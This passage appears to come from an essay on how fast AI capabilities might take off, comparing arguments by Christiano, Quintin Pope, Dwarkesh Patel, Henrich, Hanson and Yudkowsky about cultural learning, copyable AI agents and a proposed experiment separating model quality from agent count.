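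Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that humans became far more capable than chimpanzees but doubts that AI will make a similar leap. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology or build up a culture, so small changes could produce a large gain once those abilities began to matter. AI developers constantly select for useful abilities, so he expects them to find such gains earlier and in smaller steps. He added in 2022 that animal breeding is a better analogy for training an AI than natural selection, because breeders select for the traits they want.

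Quintin Pope made a related argument in 2023. For most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once culture let people pass on what they learned, human abilities rose quickly because there was so much to gain. Language models begin with the world's written culture, so they cannot get the same gain again. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI will repeat the human leap in the same form, but it does not rule out a different kind of leap.

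The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described such a leap in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He thinks most people focus too much on how intelligent a single AI will be and overlook the advantages AIs have from being digital. A company could copy its best engineer thousands of times, experience included, and combine what the copies learn. These advantages would remain even if no copy were cleverer than a person. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), also count easy copying among the advantages of machines, so the two arguments can be combined.

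Henrich's published view is more an account of the mechanism than a forecast. *Machine culture* treats AI as a change in how ideas arise, spread and survive among people and machines together, and gives no date for machines to overtake us. This fits the collective brain hypothesis, which predicts how invention changes with the number or variety of learners, but not when those changes will happen.

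Hanson's conclusion follows if a single clever AI system faces a whole society. It is much weaker if the AI is itself a population of agents, because under the hypothesis that population has the same advantages as any large, well-connected group. Human groups grow slowly and have to teach every child again, and copying AI agents removes both limits. But copying doesn't provide variety or quick feedback from the world, which AI agents need just as much as people do.

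OpenAI used both a new model and a very large fleet of agents to get the Navier–Stokes result, so it is unclear how much was due to the number of agents and how much to the better model. Running the same model with 1, 100 and 10,000 agents, with the same total computing time for each run, would begin to separate the two effects. Hanson and Yudkowsky would expect different results, and an AI company could do the experiment in a few weeks.
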